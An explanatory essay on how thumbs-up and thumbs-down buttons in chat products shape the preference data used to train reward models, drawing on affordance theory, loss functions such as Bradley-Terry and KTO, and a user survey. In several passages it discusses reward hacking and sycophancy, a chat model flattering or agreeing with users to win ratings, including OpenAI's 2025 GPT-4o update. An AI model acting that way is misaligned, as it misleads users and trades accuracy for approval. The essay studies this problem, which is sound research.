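# How the affordances of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons shape the data that trains chat models

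## What an affordance is and how a rating button can have one

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon beneath their answers. A user can click one of them, or ignore both and type the next question. Clicking takes a second, and the user doesn't have to explain the rating. Some companies later use the clicks to train a new version of the model or to choose between two versions, so this small part of the interface can influence how a chat model talks to everyone who uses it.

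A chat model is a large language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the company then adjusts it towards answers that people find useful and acceptable, relying heavily on preference data (records of which answers people favoured). *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater decides which is better (a pairwise comparison). A second model, the reward model, learns from many such judgments to predict how a person would rate unrated answers. The company then tunes the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

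A thumb is a binary rating of a single answer, given in one click. The user who gives it has read no rating guidelines and usually has no second answer to compare. Such ratings can still be used to train reward models. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI took feedback on non-factual answers that users had sent through ChatGPT's interface, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on the mixture. As a result, GPT-4 invented facts less often than GPT-3.5.

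That was a success, but a reward model only approximates what its makers want, and tuning pushes the chat model towards whatever scores well. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward without serving the purpose of the measurement. The form that matters most for thumbs buttons is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People may well click thumbs-up on flattery, and a model that learns from their clicks may flatter more.

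Three claims about the buttons are easy to confuse: that the interface affects who rates and when, that this unevenness distorts a reward model, and that a different interface would do better. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Lopsided ratings might make little difference by the end of training, and a more elaborate feedback form might put off so many users that the company gets worse data than before. The theory of affordances bears mainly on the first claim, and it originated well outside computing.

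### Seats, postboxes and screens

The affordances of an environment are "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", for good or ill. The psychologist James J. Gibson gave this definition in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, where he also said that he had made up the noun. He had been using it since the 1960s. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he meant it to replace the philosophers' word "value".

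A surface affords sitting, for example, if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high. Adults and children have different knee heights, so whether a ledge affords sitting depends on both the ledge and the person's body. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Warren published the first experiment on affordances in 1984. He asked people to judge whether they could climb stairs of various heights. They judged correctly, and their answers varied with the length of their legs.

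Gibson argued that an object's affordance remains even as its attraction for a person comes and goes. A postbox affords mailing to anyone who can write a letter and whose community has a postal system, even when that person has no letter to send. Gibson was responding to the Gestalt psychologists, who had noticed that objects seem to attract people. One of them, Kurt Koffka, thought a postbox attracts a person only when they have a letter to send.

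Without a postal system, people could still put letters in a postbox, but they couldn't mail them. Similarly, a thumbs-up button gives a user some say in training only if the company stores the click and uses it. Two products can show identical icons even if only one gives users that say.

Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 with *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, and changed its meaning. In *Affordances and Design*, Norman concedes that "perceived affordance" would have been the better term. A person with a mouse can click on any pixel of a screen, so it is pointless to argue over whether an icon affords clicking. The designer needs to know whether the user sees a click there as meaningful and useful. On a screen, most of that understanding is learned convention. For example, nothing about a scroll bar itself determines which way the text should move. The raised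 thumb is surely a convention too. Norman (2008) complained of years of misuse and confusion and told designers to forget affordances and provide "signifiers", perceivable cues to what a thing is for.

William Gaver's 1991 refinement of the idea includes both the real possibility of an action and the visible cue for it. *Affordances Theory* (Pan, 2026) gives examples in which only one is present. A photograph that users can enlarge by pinching, with nothing to show that they can, has a hidden affordance, while blue underlined text that leads nowhere has a false one. A rating button can have both problems. Users may not know that their click could reach a training set, and they may expect a thumbs-down to make the model do better in the same conversation, which it may not do.

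### The mechanisms and conditions framework

The concept's many senses had drawn criticism. In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) accepted three of the criticisms and tried to address them. These were that the definitions had become confused, that writers treated an object as either affording an action or not, with nothing in between, and that they did not account for differences between the people who use an object. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, expanded this approach, now called the mechanisms and conditions framework, into a book, *How Artifacts Afford* (2020).

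*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) clears up the confusion over definitions by distinguishing features, affordances and outcomes. A feature is a property of the object, an outcome is what people do with that property, and an affordance connects the two. With rating buttons, the two icons are the feature, the ease of giving a one-click verdict is an affordance, and a store of several million clicks is an outcome. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that ecological psychologists still disagree over whether affordances are properties of objects or relations between objects and animals, but the three-part distinction is probably enough for studying an interface.

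Pan notes that Gibson's view implies a staircase is either climbable or not, which leaves no room for one that is steep, slippery or half blocked. Davis had begun to address this problem in a 2015 post on The Society Pages, after a student asked about the difference between a wooden privacy fence and a rope around a plot of land. Both are meant to keep people off the property, but the class decided that the fence works as an order to stay out and the rope as a polite request. Davis proposed four verbs for such differences of force: request, demand, allow and encourage. Davis's article with Chouinard added discourage and refuse.

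The verbs are shorthand for design decisions. Saying that a web form "demands" a date of birth means that its makers built it so that users can't continue without entering one.

Requests and demands are bids, which press a course of action on a user who may not have been thinking of it. Many of the everyday examples appear in Hendrik Biweekly's *Game mechanics as demands, refusals, requests, encouragements, discouragements and allowances* (2025), an essay by the game designer Hendrik ten Napel that quotes Davis and Chouinard's definitions at length.

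- **Request:** the design favours one course of action and leaves the others open. A speed bump makes slowing down attractive, and a driver can still take it at full speed.
- **Demand:** the object works only if the user meets a condition. A locked mobile phone works only with one service provider. People do get round demands, as the owner of a jailbroken iPhone has, but it takes some effort.

Encouragement, discouragement and refusal are responses. They concern what happens when a user already wants to do something.

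- **Encourage:** the design makes a line of action easy and appealing. Facebook's status box, as Davis described it in 2015, sat in the centre of the page with the prompt "What's on your mind?"
- **Discourage:** the action is possible, but only with concerted effort. A "hookup"-style dating app that shows little biography and a flood of matches discourages the careful choice of a partner.
- **Refuse:** the design rules the action out. A cattle grid stops cows.

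The sixth verb has moved about.

- **Allow:** the object works in the same way whether or not the user takes the action. An e-mail program lets its user set up an automatic signature and runs just as well without one.

In the post on The Society Pages, Davis counted allowing among the responses and included acts that a design permits with "relative indifference or even disapproval". Davis later dropped the disapproval. Penguin Random House's table of contents for *How Artifacts Afford* puts requests and demands in one section, encouraging, discouraging and refusing in another, and allowing in a section by itself. Kozlowska's (2021) summary of the book, also titled *How Artifacts Afford*, likewise treats allowing as the neutral case, in which the design doesn't push the user either way.

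The remaining complaint was that affordance theory assumed one standard user. Davis and Chouinard address this with three conditions that determine for whom and in what circumstances a mechanism operates.

- **Perception** is what the user notices and understands about the object. Somebody who has never heard that an e-mail program can take back a sent message will not try it.
- **Dexterity** is what the user is able to do. Another person knows that the option exists but cannot find the way through the settings to switch it on.
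- **Cultural and institutional legitimacy** is the user's standing and support in using the object. A woman may have a driving licence and still believe that her gender makes her unfit to drive.

Kozlowska lists family, workplace, education, law and culture as institutions that can matter for legitimacy. The boundary between dexterity and perception is not sharp. In Laddapong's interview, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis puts skill under dexterity, but in Kozlowska's summary, perception also depends on skill.

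The right verb can depend on the conditions. Ten Napel points out that most able-bodied people can walk across a cattle grid, while somebody with a walker may hesitate. The same grid therefore refuses cows, discourages the person with a walker and allows most other people to cross.

### A form with a compulsory gender field

Davis's running example in 2015 was Facebook, which then required new users to choose a gender to sign up. The drop-down menu offered options besides male and female but had no space to write in another. A form of that kind might have a red star beside each compulsory field.

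The star beside the gender field marks a demand, because users can't create an account without answering. An unstarred space for a profile picture is a request. If the menu lacks a user's own word for their gender, the form refuses that answer. If the form shows the two most common answers at once and keeps the rest behind a link labelled "more", it encourages a quick choice and discourages a longer search. The form also allows false answers, because nothing checks them.

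People's experience of this form varies with perception, dexterity and legitimacy. Perception matters because a user who overlooks the link has only two options, however many the menu holds. A blind user has a problem of dexterity if their screen reader skips the red star, because the form will not submit and they hear no reason why. Legitimacy is the issue for a transgender user whose passport doesn't match the answer they want to give. They may wonder whether they are entitled to give it, particularly if the site later asks for identification. A man who finds "male" at the top of the list gets past the same field in a second and may not notice that the form forced him to answer.

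Afterwards the company has a seemingly complete database, with a gender in every row. The database doesn't show who answered gladly, who took the nearest available word, and who picked at random to get past the page. It also leaves out anyone who gave up and closed the browser. An analyst can't recover any of this from the database alone, but one who has also seen the form at least knows what to look for.

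When thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are optional, a user who reads an answer and moves on leaves no rating. The missing rating could mean that the user was satisfied, annoyed, or in a hurry, or didn't notice the buttons. A user who does click must rate even a half-right answer as either thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### What the framework can establish

In the interview with Laddapong, Davis says the framework can be used to map what a technology does and what social effects follow, to hold its makers to account, and to plan something better. In the gender field, for example, removing the star turns the demand into a request, adding a blank line removes the refusal, and moving the whole list onto the first screen removes the discouragement. Because the same verbs apply to every object, an analyst can also use them to compare two designs, such as a pair of thumbs and a written questionnaire,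 and can ask which users each change would help.

Kozlowska calls the mechanisms a "porous continuum", but the continuum has no units for measuring how strongly a feature affects users. A writer can say that a form discourages the longer search without specifying whether one user in fifty abandons it or one in two. Davis, in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, defines affordances as the way features shape, without determining, what a technology does. This definition avoids attributing everything to the object, but it does not specify how strong the shaping is.

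That requires counting, which a company can do by going through its logs or running an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Outsiders mostly have to survey people. When Cooper and Zafiroglu applied the framework to ChatGPT's feedback buttons, they also surveyed 526 people, and warned that their sample did not represent ChatGPT's users in general.

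The framework's weakest point is choosing which verb describes an affordance. In the comments under Davis's original post on The Society Pages, a reader asked whether any objective standard could decide this or whether it was "inextricably subjective". The reader's example was also the gender field, where some people might experience the absence of the requirement as an unwelcome demand. Nathan Jurgenson, commenting on the same page, asked for whom a request is a request and not a demand. The conditions that Davis and Chouinard later added seem to answer his question. If a field is a trivial request to one person and a serious demand to another, an analyst can use the framework to record both as facts about different users.

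But analysts also disagree about how a design affects the same user. In *Hendrik Biweekly*, ten Napel reads the heist game *Blades in the Dark* as merely requesting that players skip the detailed planning, and grants that others would call it a demand. He could not decide whether the sample scenes of play in rulebooks encourage a style of playing or request it. Ten Napel likes the framework and was sincerely trying to apply it, so his examples are more telling than a hostile one would be.

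According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, Davis regards the mechanisms as a tool for critical analysis, not a taxonomy of features. Each verb may describe a different aspect of the same feature, so a feature can fall under several verbs. Gibson held a similar view of objects in general. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and people can use it without deciding which it really is.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expects one correct label per button, but it is less help to a reader judging whether a particular analysis is wrong. Suppose one analyst writes that a thumbs-down icon discourages complaints because another window opens after the click, and a colleague thinks the icon merely allows them. Rereading the definitions will not settle the disagreement. The analysts can come close to settling it by agreeing on a quantity to measure. For rating buttons, the obvious choice is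 the rating propensity, the probability that a user who is satisfied, or dissatisfied, with an answer clicks a button at all. If dissatisfied users click less often with the extra window than without it, the first analyst has a point, whichever verb the two choose.

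## How a click becomes a reward

A click passes through five steps before it changes how a chat model answers. The company logs the conversation, the user clicks or doesn't, and an engineer turns the outcome into a label. A reward model then learns to predict the labels, and the company uses the reward model's scores to train the chat model or to pick the best of several answers. Uneven clicking can do a lot of damage or almost none, depending on how the engineers treat the clicks and what is uneven about them.

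### From a conversation to a label

A single click can submit much more than a rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking either thumb may put the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Gemini users can stop Google from improving its models with their chats by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. If they then send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who has just described a medical problem therefore has a reason not to click that is unrelated to the quality of the answer.

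*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the measurement an interface takes from the reward signal engineers derive from it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can register three outcomes: up, down and no click. The usual label has only two values, 1 and 0, so engineers have to decide how to handle unrated answers.

One option is to discard the unrated answers and train on the rest, with thumbs-up as 1 and thumbs-down as 0, but this leaves a small sample from users who chose to respond. Another is to keep every answer and label it 1 if it got a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with heart reactions, so every message without a heart became a negative example. Keeping every answer uses all the traffic, but an answer that satisfied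 a reader who didn't click gets the same label as one that angered a reader.

Partial feedback is an old problem in machine learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces one version to 2016, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets feedback on only some of its experiences. In a chat product, users choose which responses to rate.

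### Scoring pairs and scoring single answers

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. The standard way to train it, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, derives from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

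$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance.

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that the rater chose and the answer that the rater rejected. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

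$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and little is left to learn. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The chosen answer may only be the less bad of the two. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the model can still learn from a comparison when every answer shown to the rater is wrong.

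A thumb comes without a rejected partner. Engineers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the best-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, but that takes several rated answers to the same prompt, and a chat user normally gets one. Single ratings fit more naturally with binary cross-entropy, a loss for predicting a yes or a no:

$$L = -\left[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right], \qquad p = \sigma(r)$$

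The label $s$ is 1 or 0, and $p$ is the model's estimate of the chance that $s$ is 1. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of developing the model behind its social chat characters, uses this loss to train separate classifiers for several user signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

Suppose users see the same answer many times and a fraction $f$ of the labels are 1. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability $p$ equals $f$. Cross-entropy thus teaches the model how often the label occurs in the training data, whereas Bradley-Terry only teaches it differences between answers' scores. Real users rarely see identical answers, so the model has to estimate the frequency from similar conversations. If the frequency of thumbs-up is a poor guide to satisfaction, the predictions of a perfectly trained classifier will be too.

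Feedback on single answers can also have more than two grades. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions into four grades, with positive engagement ranked above a message correcting an error. Its loss uses the order of the grades without requiring equal steps between them.

### From scores to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate the chat model's answers, covering whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The effect of a click-based signal depends on its weight in this mixture as well as its accuracy.

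The usual training objective also contains a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024) that without this penalty, a model could raise its reward while losing qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as correct grammar.

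Rejection sampling uses the same scores more simply. In the version that *CharacterFlywheel* describes, Meta takes a real prompt from user traffic, picks the most suitable of several candidate models and has it write a number of answers, which the reward model scores. Meta adds the highest-scoring answer to a dataset only if its score reaches a preset threshold, and the next version of the chat model learns to imitate the answers in that dataset.

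### Training on thumbs without a reward model

Some methods drop the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers labeled good or bad, which is the form in which thumbs arrive. Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes against a reference point and usually give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

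KTO defines the reward of an answer by how much likelier training has made it:

$$r_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The reward is positive if the model in training is more likely than the starting model to write the answer, and negative if it is less likely. KTO compares this with a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence between the two models, which tracks how far the model has moved in general. The loss for one labelled answer is

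$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\right] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\right] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ now controls how quickly the curve flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples.

To reduce the loss, the model has to raise the rewards of good answers above the reference point and push those of bad answers below it. If it raises the rewards of good answers through a crude change that affects everything, the reference point rises too and the loss doesn't fall. The model improves only by learning what distinguishes the good answers. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so examples with extreme rewards barely influence training. This offers some protection against misclicks, but Ethayarajh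 and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. If there is one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. For tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters more, such as preventing toxic language, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

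KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a public dataset with only one answer kept per prompt. This removed every pair and 72% of the training data. The KTO model still won 63.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, against 60.0% for a DPO model trained on the pairs. Both figures have a margin of error of nearly four points, so it's safer to say that the two models tied, which is still impressive given how much less data KTO used.

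Another experiment seems even closer to the situation of a company with lopsided feedback. The researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, adjusted the weights, and found that KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama-7B. But they discarded the examples at random, so the remaining ones were a fair sample of the good answers. Users don't choose at random which answers to rate. The experiment therefore shows that KTO can work with few thumbs-up, but not what happens when the missing thumbs-up would have gone to a particular kind of answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn more broadly that feedback may align a model to "an unrepresentative subset of the population".

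They recommend KTO when feedback is binary to begin with, especially if one label is much more common than the other. They expect DPO to work better for pairs with little noise and few contradictions. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to language models that refine a whole passage over several rounds. *SLIME* (2026) proposes another training method but still lists the handling of extreme imbalances among KTO's strengths.

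### What companies have disclosed

Meta has published the most detail about training on reactions, including its loss functions and the results of live tests. OpenAI has disclosed that it used ChatGPT feedback in its work on GPT-4's factual errors, and that it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI also looks at thumbs and side-by-side preferences in small A/B tests before a release, so clicks can help select a model that wasn't trained on them.

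It is less clear how long thumbs feedback has been part of the reward. OpenAI's account of the April update describes thumbs data as an "additional reward signal" that the update introduced. A statement from a few days earlier, reposted by a user on OpenAI's community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), presents thumbs feedback as one of the ways the company generally teaches its models. Both can be true if the company had previously used the feedback in some other way.

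Other companies have mostly published only what they may do with feedback. Anthropic may use it to analyse its services, conduct research, study user behaviour and train models. Google may use it to develop "machine-learning technologies". According to Google's *Feedback*, the company records thumbs and occasional side-by-side votes in Google AI Studio, a workbench for developers, and keeps the answers that users rejected in those votes.

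The same thumb icon can have different consequences within one product, depending on the user's account. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* covers Gemini Notebook, a research tool that works from a user's own files. Google doesn't use an ordinary user's content to directly train its foundation models unless the user gives feedback. For people with a Google Workspace account from an employer or school, it doesn't train on the content even if they click a thumb.

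A company may have permission to train on clicks without doing so. According to Lambert, companies train on product feedback in some applications and only evaluate models with it in others. For the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, outsiders don't know which loss function the companies apply to thumbs, if any, or what they do with unrated answers. They also don't know how much weight a click-based reward gets, or whether anyone corrects it for which users click.

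### How rating propensities enter the reward

The effect of uneven clicking on the reward follows from elementary probability. The derivation below is not a published finding, and its numbers are invented.

Let $q$ be the chance that a user is satisfied with an answer. Let $s_+$ be the rating propensity of satisfied users and $s_-$ that of dissatisfied users. Assume that clicks are sincere, so satisfied users only ever click thumbs-up and dissatisfied users only thumbs-down. Each time the company shows the answer, the chance of a thumbs-up is $q s_+$ and the chance of a thumbs-down is $(1-q)s_-$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a thumbs-up among rated answers:

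$$\text{odds} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{s_+}{s_-}$$

If engineers discard the unrated answers and train with cross-entropy, the reward model learns these odds. The company wants to know $q/(1-q)$, which reflects how many people the answer satisfied, but the odds also depend on $s_+/s_-$, which reflects how people use the buttons and is affected by the interface. If a comment box opens after a thumbs-down and discourages some dissatisfied users from rating, $s_-$ falls and the odds rise, although the answer is no better.

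Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the difference between two answers' scores becomes

$$r_A - r_B = \left[\log\frac{q_A}{1-q_A} - \log\frac{q_B}{1-q_B}\right] + \left[\log\frac{s_{+A}}{s_{-A}} - \log\frac{s_{+B}}{s_{-B}}\right]$$

If $s_+/s_-$ is the same for both answers, the last bracket is zero, and the reward model puts the two answers in the right order even if dissatisfied users are fifty times as likely to click as satisfied ones. A large number of thumbs-down clicks is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust the ranking.

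The ratio can also vary between prompts without doing much harm. People may be readier to click in a conversation about a break-up than in one about a spreadsheet, but in reinforcement learning the model learns to choose between answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a result from the original work on DPO showing that adding to every reward an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the best model under the KL-penalised objective.

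The order can go wrong when the ratio depends on the answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. Answer A is a terse formula that works for 80% of the people who try it. Satisfied users paste it into their spreadsheet and rarely come back, so only 0.2% of them click. Answer B is a friendly explanation that satisfies 70%, and 1% of its satisfied users click. Dissatisfied users click 1% of the time in both cases. If the company shows each answer 100,000 times, it gets these results:

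| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 160 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied users | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 300 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 44% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all showings | 0.16% | 0.70% |

A reward model fitted to the ratings would score B well above A, although A satisfied 10,000 more people. Collecting more clicks won't help, because ten million showings would produce the same percentages with less uncertainty. A gap smaller than fivefold between the satisfied users' propensities to click could also put B ahead. With these values of $q$, A scores below B whenever $s_+/s_-$ for A is less than about 58% of the figure for B. If 0.5% of A's satisfied users clicked, for example, A would score 67%, still below B.

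If unrated answers count as negatives, a thumbs-down and a missing click get the same label, so $s_-$ drops out and the model instead learns $q s_+$, the chance of a thumbs-up per showing. In the example, A does even worse, and B's value is more than four times A's. This labelling is also more sensitive to how readily users click. A provocative answer might make both satisfied and dissatisfied users twice as likely to click. The ratio $s_+/s_-$ would stay the same, so a model trained only on rated answers would be unaffected, but $q s_+$ would double.

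KTO has the same weakness. The number of good examples of A it trains on is proportional to $q s_+$, and the number of bad ones to $(1-q)s_-$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to every answer in the dataset, so they can compensate for a general shortage of thumbs-up but not for one specific to terse formulas.

A constant ratio preserves the ranking of answers but still distorts their scores. If B's users clicked at the same rates as A's, A would score 44% and B 32%. The order is right, but a rejection-sampling threshold of 50% would throw out both answers, even though most people liked them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes production ratings as "missing not at random", because the chance that a user rates an answer depends on its quality. This biases estimates of a product's average quality, but it distorts the ranking of answers only if the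 ratio also differs between them. How much it differs in real products is an empirical question.

The derivation also treats user satisfaction as a measure of answer quality. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering answer has a high $q$, and the reward model will score it higher even if every user clicks every time. Sycophancy can therefore come from what users like, which users click, or both, and evening out click rates removes only the part caused by which users click.

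### What a side-by-side comparison repairs

In a pairwise comparison, one person judges both answers at the same time, so neither answer can gain from being shown to someone who clicks more readily or is in a better mood. In the spreadsheet example, users vote with one click whether they prefer the terse formula or the explanation. If both groups are equally likely to vote, that likelihood cancels out, and each answer's share of the votes equals the share of participating users who prefer it. The Bradley-Terry loss can then fit rewards to those preferences.

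This doesn't account for users who don't take part. Google describes feedback in AI Studio as voluntary, and people who like comparing answers may prefer different answers from everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user in five responds to half the requests to compare and prefers A 40% of the time, while the others respond to 5% of requests and prefer A 70% of the time. A would win 64% of the votes if everybody voted, but it wins only 49% of the votes cast. Image generators have less of this problem. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that such companies train on the user's selection. Selecting a picture is part of using the product, so the data doesn't come only from people who enjoy giving feedback.

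Comparisons are noisy in other ways. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers that he was asked to choose between, and their content is nearly identical. Some public comparison sites let users declare a tie. Without that option, a user who sees no difference has to skip the question or pick one arbitrarily. When both answers are bad, a vote for the better one hides the failure that a thumbs-down would have recorded.

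Timing is harder to fix because the user has to choose between the two answers before trying either. They can reward code for looking cleaner, but not for still working a week later. With thumbs, the user can rate an answer later if the icons stay beneath it, though they have to come back and find it.

In a chat product, the person who votes on an answer is usually the person who wrote the prompt, and they may prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether someone else should judge the answers, to avoid sycophancy. A company that pays its raters can arrange this.

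## What ChatGPT's feedback features invite and resist

Cooper and Zafiroglu used Davis's framework to ask what ChatGPT's feedback features make easy or hard, and how this shapes users' influence on later models. They surveyed users in May 2023, examined the interface, and concluded that it encourages simple, frequent, individual feedback about performance and discourages feedback from groups. They didn't train a model or have access to the feedback OpenAI had collected, so their study is evidence about who gives feedback and what kind they give, not about whether that feedback distorts a reward model.

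### From a contest to a menu of complaints

When ChatGPT launched, the comparisons used to train its reward model came from people OpenAI calls AI trainers, who ranked alternative answers to messages from their own chats with the model. OpenAI (2022) asked the public instead for reports of harmful outputs in ordinary use, novel risks, and mistakes by the content filter, hoping to learn about problems it didn't already know of.

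OpenAI also offered prizes for feedback. Its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) let registered adult users submit free-form feedback from 30 November to 31 December, and up to twenty of them would win $500 in API credits. Three employees would judge the entries, giving equal weight to insight into real-world harms, novelty, and ideas about how to hear from more kinds of people.

The everyday feedback features called for much less. In May 2023, clicking either thumb opened a window with a text box and check boxes. Cooper and Zafiroglu trace the check boxes to the "helpful, honest, and harmless" framework, a common summary in alignment research of what a chat model should be. Users who regenerated an answer could also rate the second one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a list of complaint categories had replaced the text box that followed a thumbs-down, and ChatGPT sometimes showed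 two answers side by side for the user to choose between.

The later history is patchier. Posts on OpenAI's community forum fill some of the gaps, although each describes only what one person saw, often on an unknown date. In *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, a user welcomes a new option for complaining that the model is lazy but misses the thumbs-up, which had apparently been removed. Without a thumbs-up, satisfied users cannot give a rating, so every rating is a complaint. A post in *How does the Feedback really work?* mentions pop-up questions about how the conversation is going. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* describes a trial of a feedback panel inside the chat, which would save users from opening a separate form.

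A user can report a harmful answer by clicking thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. There is also a separate web form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to the rating buttons from 21 September to 30 October 2026, but answers have been able to combine text with diagrams, calculators and games since 7 October. If one pair of buttons still covers the whole answer, a user who likes the explanation but finds that the calculator is broken has to give both the same rating.

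At least some business accounts seem to have different feedback features, although Cooper and Zafiroglu write that the features are identical for all users of a given interface. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a user reports that a ChatGPT Teams account had no thumbs and that a new Pro account did. This would fit OpenAI's policy of not training on business customers' content by default. In the Playground, a test page for developers, members of an organisation see a thumbs-down button only if the account's owner has switched on feedback sharing, according to OpenAI's help page. This is a literal case of institutional legitimacy, because somebody else in the organisation decides whether the user gets a button. Ratings may therefore under-represent what people do with these models at work.

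### What 526 users reported

Cooper and Zafiroglu posted their 45-question survey on their own social media accounts, on forums including GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenAI's own, and on a ChatGPT server on Discord. They recruited more people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Prolific candidates first answered two screening questions, one about using chatbots and one about submitting feedback.

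The 526 respondents were not typical of the public. More than three quarters were between 18 and 34, 63.1% were men, and only 23 people lived in North America. About 41% had seriously used AI, machine learning or data science tools before ChatGPT, and about a fifth worked or had worked in the field. All of them were early adopters, since surveys that spring found that only 14% to 16% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that the sample doesn't statistically represent even the users who give feedback.

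| Kind of feedback | Respondents who had ever given it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% |
| Comparison after regenerating | 62.9% |
| Open text | 29.0% |
| Any of the three | 84.2% |

Because of the screening, these figures don't show what share of ChatGPT users give feedback. Comparing the rows with each other is safer, but the text box opened only after a click on a thumb. Of the 400 people who had clicked one, 38% had also written something, which is still a minority but higher than the 29.0% figure.

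Of the respondents who used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. They could still have rated only a small share of answers, because one "time" may include twenty answers, and somebody who rates a single answer in each session could truthfully tick "every time". The corresponding figure for comparisons after regenerating is 47.4%. Cooper and Zafiroglu present it as a share of the times people had used ChatGPT, but the answer options in their appendix refer to the times people had regenerated a response. The two percentages therefore have different denominators and don't show which kind of feedback people gave more often.

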